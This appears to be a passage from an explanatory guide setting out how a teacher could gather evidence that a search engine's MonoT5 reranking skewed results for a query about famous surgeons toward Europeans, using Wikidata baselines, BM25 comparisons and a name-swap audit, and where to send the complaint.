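| Step | Evidence she needs | The reply it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prove what she saw | The exact query, date and time, her settings, and a screenshot of all ten results | "We can't reproduce that list" |
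| 2. Identify the model | Its name and version, or the label on the page if there is nothing better | "We've changed the model since then" |
| 3. Show the skew | Each surgeon's country, where she found it, and how many have none listed | "Your labels are wrong" |
| 4. Show that the ranking contributed | A baseline and a comparison list | "Wikipedia just has more Europeans" |
| 5. Ask for something specific | The standard she is applying and the change she wants | "Nobody agrees on the right mix" |

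The fourth step is the hardest. For a baseline, she could count the surgeons in Wikidata by country. Wikidata is independent of the search engine she is checking, although its citizenship data has gaps. If 40% of the surgeons are European, ten names picked at random would include eight or more Europeans only about one time in 80. If 60% are European, that would happen about one time in six, and her single list would be weak evidence. A ranking isn't a random draw, since fame affects it, but the strength of her evidence still depends heavily on the baseline. She could strengthen her case with related queries, such as "pioneering surgeon", as long as she doesn't count the same people repeatedly.

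For comparison, she could search for "famous African surgeon" on the same day with the same model. If ten suitable biographies appear, the collection contains them and the original search left them off the first page. She could also switch to BM25. If its first ten results are more varied, MonoT5's reordering probably added to the skew.

Only the operator knows how many African surgeons were among MonoT5's 100 candidates, so she should ask for that number in her complaint. If there were none, replacing MonoT5 wouldn't help.

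The most convincing comparison changes only one thing. Rezk and colleagues cite an audit of CV screening by Wilson and Caliskan, who changed only the names on identical CVs and then ranked them against a job description. Similarly, a researcher with the model could copy a biography, change only the surgeon's country and name, and see whether MonoT5 scores the copy lower. The teacher can't do this from the search page.

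She then has to find someone to send it all to. Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't apply because she isn't contesting a restriction on her own content. Even if the page were Google's, she couldn't use the UK rules, because she isn't a publisher whose site has lost its place. She can write to a researcher or to the operator, who doesn't have to answer. If Wikipedia has no biographies of the surgeons she had in mind, she can write them herself, and they will become searchable when the operator next updates its copy of Wikipedia.
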